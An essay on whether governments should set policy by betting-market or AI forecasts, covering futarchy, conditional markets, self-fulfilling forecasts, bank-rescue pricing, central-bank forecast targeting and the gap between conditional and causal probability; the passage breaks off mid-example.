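# Should Governments Act on Market or AI Forecasts of Their Own Policies' Outcomes?

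## The proposal to choose policies by forecast

Governments already consult forecasts when they choose between policies. A finance ministry projects how a tax cut will affect growth, for example, but ministers can ignore the projection. A more ambitious proposal is for the government to obtain forecasts of each option's outcome from a betting market or an AI system, and to choose the policy on that basis. The best-known version is futarchy, which the economist Robin Hanson named and proposed in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2000). Voters would choose the measure of national welfare, and the government would choose policies according to betting-market forecasts of their effect on that measure.

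Suppose a government is deciding whether to pass a stimulus bill, a package of extra public spending meant to pull the economy out of a slump. It wants to know how likely unemployment is to be below 5% in two years if the bill passes, and how likely if it fails. It could open a betting market on each question and use the prices as probabilities. Or it could ask an AI forecaster, usually a language model with search tools and a research procedure, which would estimate both probabilities from the bill, the economic data and the record of earlier stimulus packages. If the forecasts are 70% with the bill and 55% without it, the government passes the bill.

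### From a price to a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay according to a future event. Suppose a contract pays $1 if unemployment is below 5% on a chosen date, and nothing otherwise. At a price of 70 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 80% expects to gain 10 cents by buying, and one who puts it at 60% expects to gain 10 cents by selling. Their trades move the price until nobody with money and relevant knowledge sees a profit in moving it further. If it settles at 70 cents, observers interpret that as a 70% chance that unemployment will be below 5%.

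The reading is approximate because, as Hanson points out, it ignores differences in what money is worth to traders in different states of the world. This could matter a good deal for a stimulus bill. A contract that pays out in a healthy economy pays when traders need the money least, so they may bid less for it than the true probability would justify.

The main reason to take such prices seriously is their record against other forecasters. Hanson collects the comparisons available by 2007. Betting markets came closer than major national polls to US presidential results in 451 of 596 comparisons, and a market among Hewlett-Packard staff beat the company's official printer sales forecasts six times out of eight. Florida orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts. Hanson concedes that no study had compared market prices with the estimates of academic-style institutions, which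 would be the natural alternative on a question like the stimulus. Nobody in these cases used the price to decide the outcome it forecast.

An AI can forecast without a trading partner, but it needs to be graded in a way that favours honest answers. A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the best score, on average, for reporting the probability the forecaster believes. The most familiar is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of a 70% chance that unemployment will fall below 5% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it does and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not.

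Under this rule, forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises the expected penalty to 0.25. Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* expects a penalty of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster's report doesn't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when the report equals the belief. This argument assumes that the report doesn't influence the outcome, an assumption that no longer holds when a government acts on the report.

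A scoring rule can be used to run a market. *Conditional Markets*, a set of 2002 slides by Hanson, describes the market scoring rule, under which anyone may change a shared forecast at any time and receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the old one. Hanson illustrates it with a logarithmic score, but the Brier score also works. Under the Brier score with $100 at stake, a trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% gains $16 if the event happens and loses $24 if it does not. A trader who believes the probability is 70% expects to gain $4 on average from that move, while one who believes it is 50% expects to lose $4. The sponsor covers a loss with a known limit and gets a usable price even when only one or two people know anything about the question, which may be the normal situation for obscure policy questions.

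### Bets that the exchange refunds

An ordinary prediction market on unemployment gives the ministry one number, which combines the unemployment expected if the bill passes with the unemployment expected if it fails. *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!*, a July 2026 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, shows how awkward it is to separate the two estimates.

The post uses the example of a day when a scandal hit Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine. The market's estimate of the chance that Platner would drop out rose from 9% to 96%, and its estimate of the chance of a Democratic win rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by the 87-point rise suggests that Platner's presence was lowering the party's chance of winning by about 10 points. This calculation assumes that the scandal affected the party's chances only by making Platner more likely to withdraw,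 and nobody could have done it before the scandal happened.

Conditional markets estimate the two numbers directly, because the exchange refunds every bet unless a stated condition comes true. For example, a trader might pay 70 cents for a contract that pays $1 if unemployment is below 5%, on condition that the stimulus bill passes. If the bill fails, the trader gets the 70 cents back. The trader can therefore ignore the bill's chance of passing and consider only the economy in the cases where it passes. A second market, with refunds if the bill passes, covers the other cases. A set of such markets, one for each option, is called a decision market.

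The same device works for a quantity as well as for a yes-or-no event. Let *W* be a measure of national welfare, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A bank can take in one dollar and hand back "welfare if adopted" and "welfare if rejected", together with the two remainders that make up the full dollar. It runs no risk, since the pieces always add up to what it took in:

| Piece | Bill passes, *W* turns out 0.62 | Bill fails, *W* turns out 0.58 |
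|---|---|---|
| Welfare if adopted | $0.62 | $0 |
| Remainder if adopted | $0.38 | $0 |
| Welfare if rejected | $0 | $0.58 |
| Remainder if rejected | $0 | $0.42 |
| All four together | $1.00 | $1.00 |

Traders then swap "welfare if adopted" for some fraction of a "dollar if adopted", and that fraction is the forecast. If the bill has a 40% chance of passing and traders expect welfare of 0.62 when it does, "welfare if adopted" is worth 24.8 cents and "dollar if adopted" is worth 40 cents, a ratio of 0.62. If the chance of passage rises to 80%, both values double and the ratio stays at 0.62. Hanson writes the result as E[W|N], expected welfare given the new policy, and compares it with E[W|Q], expected welfare given the status quo. These conditional estimates give the outcome to expect on learning that an option was chosen, which can differ from the outcome that choosing it would cause.

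A government could use an AI forecaster in much the same way, asking it to forecast outcomes with and without a bill and scoring only the forecast whose condition came true. Whether the forecasts come from a market or an AI, one of the two can never be checked. If the bill passes, for example, nobody finds out how accurate the forecast for rejecting it was.

### Futarchy

*My Best Idea* (2026), a blog post by Hanson, dates the first public version of decision markets to 25 April 1996 and describes it as combining two older ideas. Economists had long held that speculative markets gather scattered information well, and decision theorists had shown that information is useful mainly when it bears on a particular choice. Together, these ideas suggest running markets on what would happen under each available decision, rather than on whatever is in the news.

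That same year the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university exchange, was already trading something close to it. *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems* (Berg and Rietz, 2003) describes contracts on each party's share of the presidential vote, conditional on who won the Republican nomination. By Hanson's account of the prices, traders always expected at least one other candidate to do better against Bill Clinton than Bob Dole, the eventual nominee, would. Republicans could have seen these prices before they chose. Dole lost, but that hardly shows whether another candidate would have done better.

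Futarchy extends the method to a whole government. The argument for it starts from the premise that democracies often adopt policies that hurt most of their own voters, and that in many cases somebody knew beforehand that the policy was bad. In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson adds that simply handing power to the experts would not help, because they might then serve themselves and would soon stop being the relevant experts. With a betting market, nobody has to decide who the experts are, because people who know they are ignorant stay out and those who don't realize it lose money until they stop betting.

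Elected representatives would still say what the country wants, by defining a welfare measure that Hanson calls GDP+, and would oversee the agencies that calculate it after the fact. His simplest version averages the square root of each period's GDP over the future, discounting by a few percent a year. More detailed versions add lifespan, leisure, environmental quality and happiness, or sum over regions and income groups so that gains to the poor count for more. It is disputed whether any such number can represent what a public values.

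Anyone could propose a policy for a fee of $100,000, and the state would pay back ten times that amount if the proposal passed. A proposal would become law as soon as the market price of welfare given the proposal was clearly higher than the price of welfare given no change. Because prices fluctuate for no good reason, Hanson offers a sample definition of "clearly". The gap between the two prices would have to be at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. A proposal would also fail if traders clearly expected it to lower welfare as the legislature will define it a year later. This rule guards against policies that exploit a mistake in today's definition, on the assumption that representatives will have noticed the mistake by then. Courts could still strike down laws that breach constitutional rights.

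Hanson compares himself to an engineer who will work on a concept with a 5% chance of success if success would return thirty times the cost. He would introduce his proposal gradually, beginning with companies and then moving on to agencies. A central bank might run three markets each week, one each for raising interest rates, lowering them and leaving them alone, with contracts that pay according to growth, unemployment and inflation over the next forty quarters. If the "raise" price stayed above the "leave alone" price all week, the bank would raise rates.

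He has also suggested a weaker step for national legislation. The legislature would write and pass bills as it does now, but a bill could not become law if the market price of welfare given the bill was clearly lower than the price without it. In the stimulus example, traders could block a package they expected to do harm but could not force one through.

In the paper, Hanson directs one argument at economists, many of whom will recommend a policy because statistical studies suggest that it raises GDP. He argues that they should then accept a market estimate too, because persuasive statistics will also persuade traders, and traders who disagree with the statistics probably have good reasons. The argument is strong as long as the price and the study estimate the same thing. But a careful study is designed to isolate the policy's effect, and it takes further argument to show that a conditional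 price isolates it too.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The US government came close to running a market of this kind in 2003. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had begun funding work on prediction markets in 2001, in a programme it later named FutureMAP. One project was the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped to design. *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*, his history of the project, describes plans to cover eight nations in the Middle East. Traders would forecast each nation's military activity, political instability and economic growth in every quarter, along with US military activity and financial involvement there. They could also bet on combinations of these, for example on how withdrawing American troops from Saudi Arabia would affect stability there and in neighbouring countries. Each bet would be a few tens of dollars, and the first stage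 was to have a hundred testers with $100 each.

On 28 July 2003 two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference against the project. In *DARPA and the Futures Market*, Dorgan (2003) told the Senate that people would be able to bet on whether Yasser Arafat would be assassinated or whether Israel would suffer a bioterrorist attack, and called the idea "unbelievably stupid". *Wyden Wins in Fight Against Government Waste* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2003) objected to the $8 million that the White House had requested for the programme and to the prospect of bidders profiting from coups and killings. The Defense Department cancelled the project on 29 July, before any public trades.

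Hanson maintains that the charge was false because the designers never planned bets on individual attacks. The Arafat example came from a faint sample screen in the background of the project's website, and nobody in Congress asked whether the offending parts could be removed. He seems to be right about the planned contracts, but the critics had some basis for the charge. The plans did include a forecast of Western casualties from terrorism, and DARPA's cancellation notice, *FutureMAP Program Canceled* (2003), gives the programme's purpose as predicting terrorist attacks in order to prevent them.

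The reasons in that notice remain more persuasive than the speeches. DARPA's director asked whether people would keep trading in a market once the authorities used its prices to prevent the attacks it forecast. He also asked whether adversaries could manipulate it. Both questions apply equally to a market that forecasts the effects of a stimulus bill. *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) reports that an offshore exchange soon listed a contract that would pay $100 if John Poindexter, the DARPA official in charge, lost his job.

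Attitudes to betting on public events have shifted since then. *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) describes the exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket handling billions of dollars in wagers during the 2026 football World Cup, amid scandals over suspected insider trading on military operations and doctored temperature readings. Decision markets remain small by comparison, and no national government has used one to decide on a law. *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*, an October 2026 report by the investment firm Galaxy, puts the money they control at $50.5 million across 22 DAOs (organisations that manage a common fund through software on a blockchain).

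### How far a government might rely on a forecast

A forecast can enter a decision in three ways. It **advises** when officials read it but remain free to decide otherwise. For example, a cabinet might see forecasts of 0.62 for passing the stimulus and 0.58 for rejecting it, and still vote either way. It **vetoes** when a clearly bad forecast blocks an option that officials have chosen, as in Hanson's weaker proposal. It **binds** when a rule fixed beforehand, such as "take the option with the highest price", turns the forecast into the decision, as in futarchy. A government can use AI forecasts in the same three ways, although forecasts that ministers have stopped contradicting may bind them in practice, regardless of the statute.

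The case for acting on forecasts, at any of these degrees, rests on five premises:

1. **The forecast is accurate.** The market or the AI system predicts the outcomes of policy better than the advice that the government would otherwise follow.
2. **It stays accurate when the government acts on it.** Publishing the forecast, or choosing by it, does not set off reactions that make it wrong.
3. **It measures what the policy causes.** The gap between the two conditional forecasts reflects the effect of the bill, and not merely what the bill's passage would reveal about the state of the economy.
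4. **It withstands those who profit from distorting it.** A construction firm that stands to win stimulus contracts cannot cheaply buy the price it wants, and neither can a minister or the supplier of the AI system.
5. **The measured outcome is what the public wants, and someone answers for the choice.** Higher *W* means a better result by the voters' own lights, and they know whom to remove if it goes badly.

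The premises can fail separately. A market might accurately forecast unemployment under either decision and still mislead about the bill's effect, if legislatures tend to pass stimulus packages only when they have private evidence of a deep recession. Forecast unemployment would then be higher with the bill than without it, even if the bill reduced unemployment. A government that followed an honest and accurate AI forecaster could still end up pursuing a welfare measure that leaves out something its citizens care about.

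Defenders can fairly answer that no existing institution meets all five. Ministry economists also make errors, lobbyists pressure them, and voters rarely learn whose projection was wrong. Hanson consistently judges a source of information by how it performs against the alternatives in the same situation. By that test, a premise may hold imperfectly and still favour the forecast. But the comparison has to include what changes when the forecast gains power. People would try much harder to corrupt a price that determined law than a ministry projection that everyone half ignores, and the price would also influence many more of the people whose behaviour it predicts.

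## When acting on a forecast changes what it forecasts

A published forecast of unemployment, unlike a weather forecast, can affect what it predicts. Employers who expect a slump may stop hiring, and ministers who expect one may pass a stimulus bill. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing or using it changes the chance of the event it describes. A government that chooses policies by forecast makes its forecasts performative on purpose, so it needs to know when they will stay accurate.

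### Forecasts that make themselves true or false

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1948) tells a parable about a solvent bank in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. Merton uses "self-fulfilling prophecy" for any false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He calls the opposite case, in which people's reactions prevent what they expect, a "suicidal prophecy". Most writers now call this a self-defeating forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example. When a service predicts light traffic on a route, drivers switch to it and fill it up.

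One of Merton's examples of racial discrimination comes close to policymaking by forecast. White trade unionists in the United States kept Black workers out of their unions because they expected Black workers to break strikes. After the First World War, thousands of Black workers, unemployed and excluded from the unions, took jobs with employers facing strikes. The unionists could then cite the strikebreaking as evidence for the policy that had produced it, which Merton calls a "reign of error". In industries where unions later admitted Black workers, Black strikebreakers virtually disappeared.

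To identify such cases, Biggs (2011) asks in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* whether a different belief would have led to a different outcome. He also requires that at least some of the people involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. This mistake is easy to make because banks do sometimes fail through insolvency, and forecasters are often right without affecting the outcome.

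This means that an influential forecaster's long record of correct forecasts doesn't by itself show whether the forecaster foresaw the outcomes or influenced them. Biggs regards experiments as the strongest proof of such influence, and cites one in which listeners were more likely to download a song if they believed it was popular. But a finance ministry can't reasonably publish false unemployment forecasts to test how employers respond.

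### When a correct public forecast exists

Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who later helped found game theory, concluded in 1928 that this problem ruled out economic forecasting. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he held that any forecast published with authority would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 with a paper on prices, and Herbert Simon replied the same year with a paper on elections. Simon asked whether a pollster could publish a correct forecast if the forecast led some voters to switch to the leader and others to the underdog. All three concluded that a correct forecast exists as long as people's reactions vary continuously with the forecast.

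Let *p* be the published probability of an event, and let *R*(*p*) be its actual probability once everyone has reacted to the publication. The forecast is correct if

*p* = *R*(*p*).

A forecast that meets this condition is a fixed point, and at least one exists if *R* has no jumps. Because *R*(*p*) is a probability, the difference *R*(*p*) − *p* is zero or above when *p* is 0 and zero or below when *p* is 1. The intermediate value theorem then guarantees that the difference equals zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that forecast is correct. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the proof uses a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

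The theorem allows more than one correct forecast. Suppose a bank's chance of failing is 5% if the published forecast is 20% or lower, climbs steadily to 95% as the forecast rises from 20% to 80%, and stays at 95% for higher forecasts. Forecasts of 5%, 50% and 95% would then all be correct. The bank will probably fail if the forecaster publishes 95% and survive if the forecaster publishes 5%. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank, and may even gain by making the outcome more predictable, according to a comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*.

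The theorem also doesn't help anyone find a fixed point. In *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), the economist Alfonso Palacio-Vera stresses how much Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know, including how the whole market works and how far people will believe the forecast, since each degree of belief leads to a different fixed point. He concludes that even if a correct forecast exists, public forecasters may never discover it.

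His own model is more encouraging for some situations than for others. It contains "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as others. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. Where there are many hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people will believe it. If everyone in a group is a tracker and believes the forecaster, they will make the forecast come true, even if the forecaster had no sound basis for it.

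Critics also doubt that the theorem's conditions hold. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. Henshel, cited in *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), objected to the assumption of continuity because he thought continuous reactions were so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem would rarely apply.

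Henshel's objection seems weak for a large crowd. Individual depositors may panic suddenly, but if they panic at different points, total withdrawals can still rise fairly smoothly. The objection is much stronger for a government, which either passes a bill or doesn't. If a government acts whenever a forecast crosses a threshold, its reaction has the kind of jump that the theorem excludes.

### A correct forecast can still serve policy badly

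Suppose a country's hospitals have an 80% chance of overflowing this winter if the government does nothing, and a 10% chance if it opens emergency wards. The government asks for a single forecast of the chance of overflow, and will open the wards if the forecast is at least 50%.

No forecast can be correct under this rule, even if the forecaster knows everything about the epidemic and the hospitals. If the forecaster publishes 50% or more, the government opens the wards and the true probability falls to 10%. If the forecaster publishes less than 50%, the government does nothing and the true probability is 80%.

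The government can restore a correct forecast by making its reaction gradual. Say that it opens the wards with a probability equal to the forecast, so that a forecast of 30% gives a 30% chance of action. The probability of overflow is then 0.1 × *p* if it acts and 0.8 × (1 − *p*) if it doesn't, which add up to 0.8 − 0.7*p*. A correct forecast must satisfy

*p* = 0.8 − 0.7*p*,

so *p* = 0.8/1.7, or about 47%. If the forecaster publishes 47%, the government acts with a probability of 47%, and the hospitals overflow with a probability of 47%.

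This forecast is perfectly accurate, but it serves the country badly. The government could have cut the risk to 10% by opening the wards, but it left the risk at 47%. A forecaster who published 100% would have done far more good, because the government would certainly have acted, but would have been wrong nine times out of ten. Under the Brier score, the expected penalty is 0.90 for the 100% forecast and about 0.25 for the 47% forecast. Grading forecasters on accuracy alone would favour the one whose forecast left the hospitals at greater risk.

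A forecaster who doesn't know how the government will react might hope to reach 47% by trial and error over many similar winters. Publishing 80% leads to overflow 24% of the time. Publishing 24% the next winter leads to overflow 63% of the time, and later rounds give 36% and 55%, gradually approaching 47%. This works because a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by only 0.7 points. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version of this result, which Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues proved for machine-learning models in 2020. When developers keep retraining a model on data that its own predictions have influenced, the model settles on a stable version if that influence is weak enough and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions.

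Trial and error can fail to find a correct forecast, even where one exists, if the government reacts more strongly to forecasts. Suppose the government never acts on forecasts below 40%, always acts on forecasts above 60%, and raises its probability of acting steadily in between. A forecast of about 49% would now be correct. But a forecaster who starts at 45% will observe overflow 62.5% of the time. If they publish 62.5% as the next forecast, the government will always act, and overflow will fall to 10%. From then on, the forecasts alternate between 10% and 80% indefinitely.

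### A price that already includes the rescue

The government could at least check the hospital forecaster's number against its own rule. When a government relies on a market price, traders will already have allowed for what they think it will do. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) analyses how this affects the information in the price. Its examples include boards that use the share price to decide whether to replace a chief executive, and regulators that use the prices of a bank's securities to decide whether to intervene.

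The problem appears even with only two kinds of bank. Traders know which kind a bank is, but the government does not. The table gives the value of the bank's shares in each case.

| | No rescue | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| Weak bank | 40 | 60 |
| Sound bank | 60 | 80 |

A government might want to rescue only weak banks, because rescues are costly and sound banks can manage without them. If traders expect it to do this successfully, a weak bank's shares could trade at 60 because a rescue is coming, the same price as a sound bank's shares without one. The government then can't tell from the price whether a bank needs rescuing.

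The government can't solve this by treating every bank priced at 60 the same way. If it rescued them all, sound banks would be worth 80, not 60. If it rescued none, weak banks would be worth 40, and at that price the government would recognize a weak bank and want to rescue it. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because if both kinds of bank have the same chance of rescue, a sound bank is still worth 20 more than a weak one, and they can't have the same price. But if their prices differ, the government can tell them apart and will rescue only the weak bank, which brings both prices back to 60.

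So no set of prices is consistent with both what traders know and what the government will do. Bond and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their general model when the agent has no information apart from the price. They suggest that in practice trade would break down, because dealers would lose money at any price they quoted.

The trouble arises only when the government's action raises the value of the traded asset. If regulators instead closed weak banks and sold their assets cheaply to repay depositors, a weak bank's shares might fall to 25 while a sound bank's stayed at 60. Regulators could then identify the weak banks from their share prices. But most policies that governments would want to guide by forecasts, such as stimulus bills and emergency wards, are meant to improve the outcome being forecast.

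The government can also solve the problem with its own information. Suppose bank inspectors can estimate, to within 8 points, what a bank would be worth without a rescue. Their estimate will be between 32 and 48 for a weak bank, and between 52 and 68 for a sound one. A price of 60 leaves two possibilities, and the estimate shows which is right. If the error could be as large as 12 points, an estimate of 50 would fit either bank. In the model of Bond and colleagues, the government can carry out its preferred policy only if its largest possible error is less than half of what a rescue adds to the bank's value, which here means less than 10 points.

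Inspectors who are just accurate enough in a simpler case may fall short when there are banks of every quality. Traders may come to expect that the government will sometimes rescue banks slightly too healthy to need it, which raises those banks' prices to the level of slightly weaker banks. The inspectors then find it harder to tell the two apart, and the government does sometimes rescue the wrong banks, as traders expected. In the model, this excessive intervention can occur when regulators watch the price of a security such as ordinary shares, while watching the price of a bank's debt can lead to too little intervention. Both errors disappear once the inspectors' information is good enough.

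Bond and colleagues assume that traders know the bank's condition perfectly, so these failures don't come from traders' ignorance. They conclude that regulators need good inspectors to use market prices well, and can't replace inspectors with prices. This is a problem for anyone who hopes markets can make up for officials' poor information.

They also find that watching the prices of both shares and debt rules out the equilibria with too much or too little intervention, as does publishing the inspectors' findings before trading begins. Neither remedy works if the inspectors know too little, and publication might make banks less willing to give them access.

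A prediction market on the government's own action works no matter how little the government knows. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the government rescues a bank. If the bank's shares trade at 60, a contract price of $1 means that the bank is weak and traders expect a rescue, while a price of zero means that the bank is sound. Outsiders must be able to observe and verify the action, as they normally could with a new law but might not with private pressure on a bank's managers.

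Committing to a rule in advance has limited benefits. A government that decides by the share price alone must treat banks with the same price in the same way, so a workable rule has to lead to a different price for each kind of bank. The government's preferred policy would lead to the same price for some weak and sound banks. Bond and colleagues prove that, when there are banks of every quality, a committed government must depart from its preferred policy over a range of bank quality at least as wide as the gain from a rescue, which is 20 points in this example. Commitment does keep the market working when the government's own information is poor.

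Real prices show some evidence of these effects. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, who found that the debt of lower-quality banks rose in price when examiners gave the banks unexpectedly poor ratings. Investors presumably expected the poor ratings to bring corrective action. Two later studies found that the price of a bank's debt was only weakly related to the bank's risk when the government was more likely to support the bank's creditors. These results fit the theory, but they don't show how often regulators have misread prices because of these effects.

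Traders may also stop looking for information if the government acts on market prices. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that a government that learns from prices can reduce speculators' incentive to trade on what they know. A trader who discovers that a bank is weak would normally sell its shares and profit when they fell. But if the selling alerts the government and leads to a rescue, the shares may recover before the trader has made any money.

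### Central banks that target private forecasts

Economists have argued about this circularity most extensively in monetary policy, because central banks have an obvious use for market forecasts. A central bank with a 2% inflation target could raise interest rates whenever investors expected inflation above 2% and cut rates whenever they expected it to be lower.

Suppose a surge in demand will push inflation to 4% unless the central bank raises rates. If investors believe the bank will respond correctly, they forecast 2%. The bank sees that forecast, concludes nothing is wrong and leaves rates alone, so inflation rises to 4%. Investors who foresaw this would forecast 4%, the bank would raise rates, and the forecast would be wrong again. The central bank is in the same position as the government facing a bank price of 60, because a reassuring forecast might mean either that no action is needed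 or that investors expect action.

In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) modeled an economy with slowly adjusting prices and shocks to supply and demand. They found that strict targeting of private inflation forecasts is typically inconsistent with any rational expectations equilibrium, in which people's expectations are correct on average given what they know. Policies close to strict targeting are likely to work badly. Looser rules that respond to forecasts are particularly likely to allow several paths for inflation, each consistent with what people expect. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

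In practice, markets might fail to give warning when it is most needed. According to a post on Econlib, an economics website, if investors trust the Federal Reserve to react to any large price movement, the movement that would have prompted a reaction may never occur. The post repeats a quip attributed to Alan Greenspan, a former Fed chairman, that a central bank responding to markets is "looking in the mirror".

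Central banks that target forecasts mostly make the forecasts themselves. Woodford, in *The Case for Forecast Targeting as a Monetary Policy Strategy*, describes how the central banks of Britain, Sweden, Norway and New Zealand project the economy's course based on how they intend to set interest rates. Their projections start from a stated policy, so their staff don't have to infer from a market price what investors think the bank will do. But the bank then depends on its own model and gives up some of the scattered information that makes markets attractive.

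### Sumner's futures market in nominal GDP

The economist Scott Sumner has tried to find a way for the market to determine monetary policy. He wants the Federal Reserve to stabilize the growth of nominal GDP, which is a country's total output at current prices, so it rises with both real growth and inflation. *A Market-Driven Nominal GDP Targeting Regime* (Sumner 2013) calls for "targeting the forecast", which means setting policy so that expected nominal GDP growth equals the central bank's target.

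In 1995, Scott Sumner published a version of his plan that would have used the price of a nominal GDP futures contract to guide monetary policy. Bernanke and Woodford then criticized this kind of plan as circular, as Sumner recalled in *We Can't Agree on Everything, George* (Cato Unbound, 2009). If the Federal Reserve aimed for 5% growth and traders trusted it to succeed, the futures price would stay at 5% whatever happened to the economy. In *Index Futures Targeting the Circularity Problem*, Woolsey (2013) agrees that the price would stay at the target. He thinks this becomes a problem if a mechanical rule makes the central bank buy or sell bonds in response to deviations in the price, since there would be no deviations to trigger those trades.

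Sumner's answer is to fix the price and look at which way people trade. The Federal Reserve would offer to buy or sell contracts at a price corresponding to its target, say 5% growth. Traders who expected 3% growth would sell, since they would profit if growth were below 5%, and traders who expected 7% would buy. If sales exceeded purchases, the Federal Reserve would know from the imbalance, rather than from the price, that the market expected growth to fall short, and it would ease monetary policy until the imbalance went away.

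A reader commenting on *Noah Smith criticizes NGDP futures targeting* (2013) argues that the circularity problem doesn't quite apply when the Federal Reserve trades NGDP futures at the target price. But speculators who think the system will work perfectly have no reason to trade, because a contract priced for 5% growth offers no profit to someone who expects 5% growth. The commenter concludes that it would be a mistake to let the quantity of money change only in response to futures trades.

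Sumner, answering a different critic on Econlib, denies that it would be a problem if few people wanted to trade the contracts. He has a good case if the Federal Reserve sets policy by its own judgement and uses the contracts as a check, because an absence of trades would then suggest that nobody sees an error large enough to be worth betting on. His claim is harder to accept if the trades are supposed to steer the money supply, because someone must then expect to profit from correcting an error that the system is meant to eliminate.

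The economist James Hamilton raised a more basic doubt in *There Are Limits to What Monetary Policy Can Accomplish* (Cato Unbound, 2009). He was still perplexed about how the futures plan would work, and he questioned whether the Federal Reserve could have achieved whatever nominal GDP growth it wanted in the last quarter of 2008. If it could not, traders could have kept selling the Fed contracts at the target price and collecting the difference as growth fell short.

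Sumner's method would also be hard to extend from monetary policy to legislation. A central bank can adjust the money supply a little every day until traders stop selling, but a legislature votes on a stimulus bill once and can't keep enlarging it by small amounts.

### Asking for a forecast of each option

The hospital forecaster was in difficulty because the government asked one question about two different things. The overall chance of overflow depends on how dangerous the winter is and on what the government will do. If *a* is the chance of overflow with the emergency wards, *b* the chance without them and *π* the probability that the government opens them, the overall forecast is

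*p* = *πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*.

The circularity arises because *π* depends on *p*. A government can remove *π* from the question by asking for *a* and *b* separately. Suppose the forecaster answers "10% if you act, 80% if you don't", and the government opens the wards. Its decision determines which situation comes about but doesn't make either forecast wrong, however abruptly its decision rule switches between acting and not acting.

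Conditional markets also solve the regulator's problem. Traders would price a weak bank at 60 if rescued and 40 if not, and a sound one at 80 and 60, so the government could tell them apart without inspectors. Bond and colleagues propose a market on government action, which solves the problem by revealing *π*. With conditional markets, the government wouldn't need to know *π*. Futarchy uses conditional prices, so neither the impossibility result for bank shares nor Bernanke and Woodford's objection applies to it directly.

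*Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a worldwide forecasting platform, recommends phrasing predictions as "if no action is taken, then ..." and showing several scenarios side by side, to avoid both panic and forecasts that fail because people acted on them. An 80% chance of overflow without action is a useful warning, but to choose between options, a government also needs a forecast of what will happen if it acts.

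The forecast for each option must still specify a definite action. "If the government acts" could mean fifty extra beds or five thousand, and a forecaster who has to guess the number is again predicting what the government will do. If ministers will choose the number after reading the forecast, the original circularity returns.

The public can also react to a conditional forecast, even if the government's choice no longer affects it. Suppose the risk without action would be 80% if no forecast were published, but people who read the forecast become more careful, and each percentage point in it lowers that risk by a fifth of a point. The correct forecast *b* then satisfies *b* = 0.8 − 0.2*b*, which gives about 67%. A large population's reactions are probably smooth enough for such a forecast to exist, but the forecaster has to know how strongly people will respond to it. Bank rescues are harder,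 because news that a bank will probably fail without help can start the run that makes it fail.

Finally, each forecast has to describe what the option would cause, not what choosing it would reveal about the circumstances. If governments usually leave the emergency wards closed only in mild winters, hospitals may seldom overflow when the wards are closed. A forecast of that pattern would be accurate, but it would mislead a government facing a severe winter.

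## Why a conditional price is not the effect of a policy

A conditional market on a stimulus bill estimates how much unemployment to expect once we learn that the bill has passed, but the government needs to know how much passing it would change unemployment. The two can differ even if every trader is honest and rational, and by enough to make a good policy look bad.

For an outcome *O* and a policy *A*, the conditional probability is

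P(*O* | *A*) = P(*O* and *A*) / P(*A*).

A conditional price covers only the circumstances in which the government adopts the policy. The causal probability, written P(*O* | do(*A*)), is the probability of the outcome if someone set the policy to *A* in all circumstances, leaving everything before the decision as it was. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

Let *s* stand for the circumstances that influence both the decision and the outcome, such as whether a recession is coming. Then

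P(*O* | *A*) = Σ P(*O* | *A*, *s*) × P(*s* | *A*)

P(*O* | do(*A*)) = Σ P(*O* | *A*, *s*) × P(*s*).

The formulas differ only in how they weight the circumstances. The first uses the probability of a recession given that the government passed the bill, and the second uses the overall probability of a recession.

### A helpful stimulus that looks harmful

Suppose a recession is as likely as not, and a stimulus would cut unemployment by one point either way, from 9% to 8% in a recession and from 5% to 4% otherwise. Average unemployment would then be 6% if the government always passed the stimulus and 7% if it never did.

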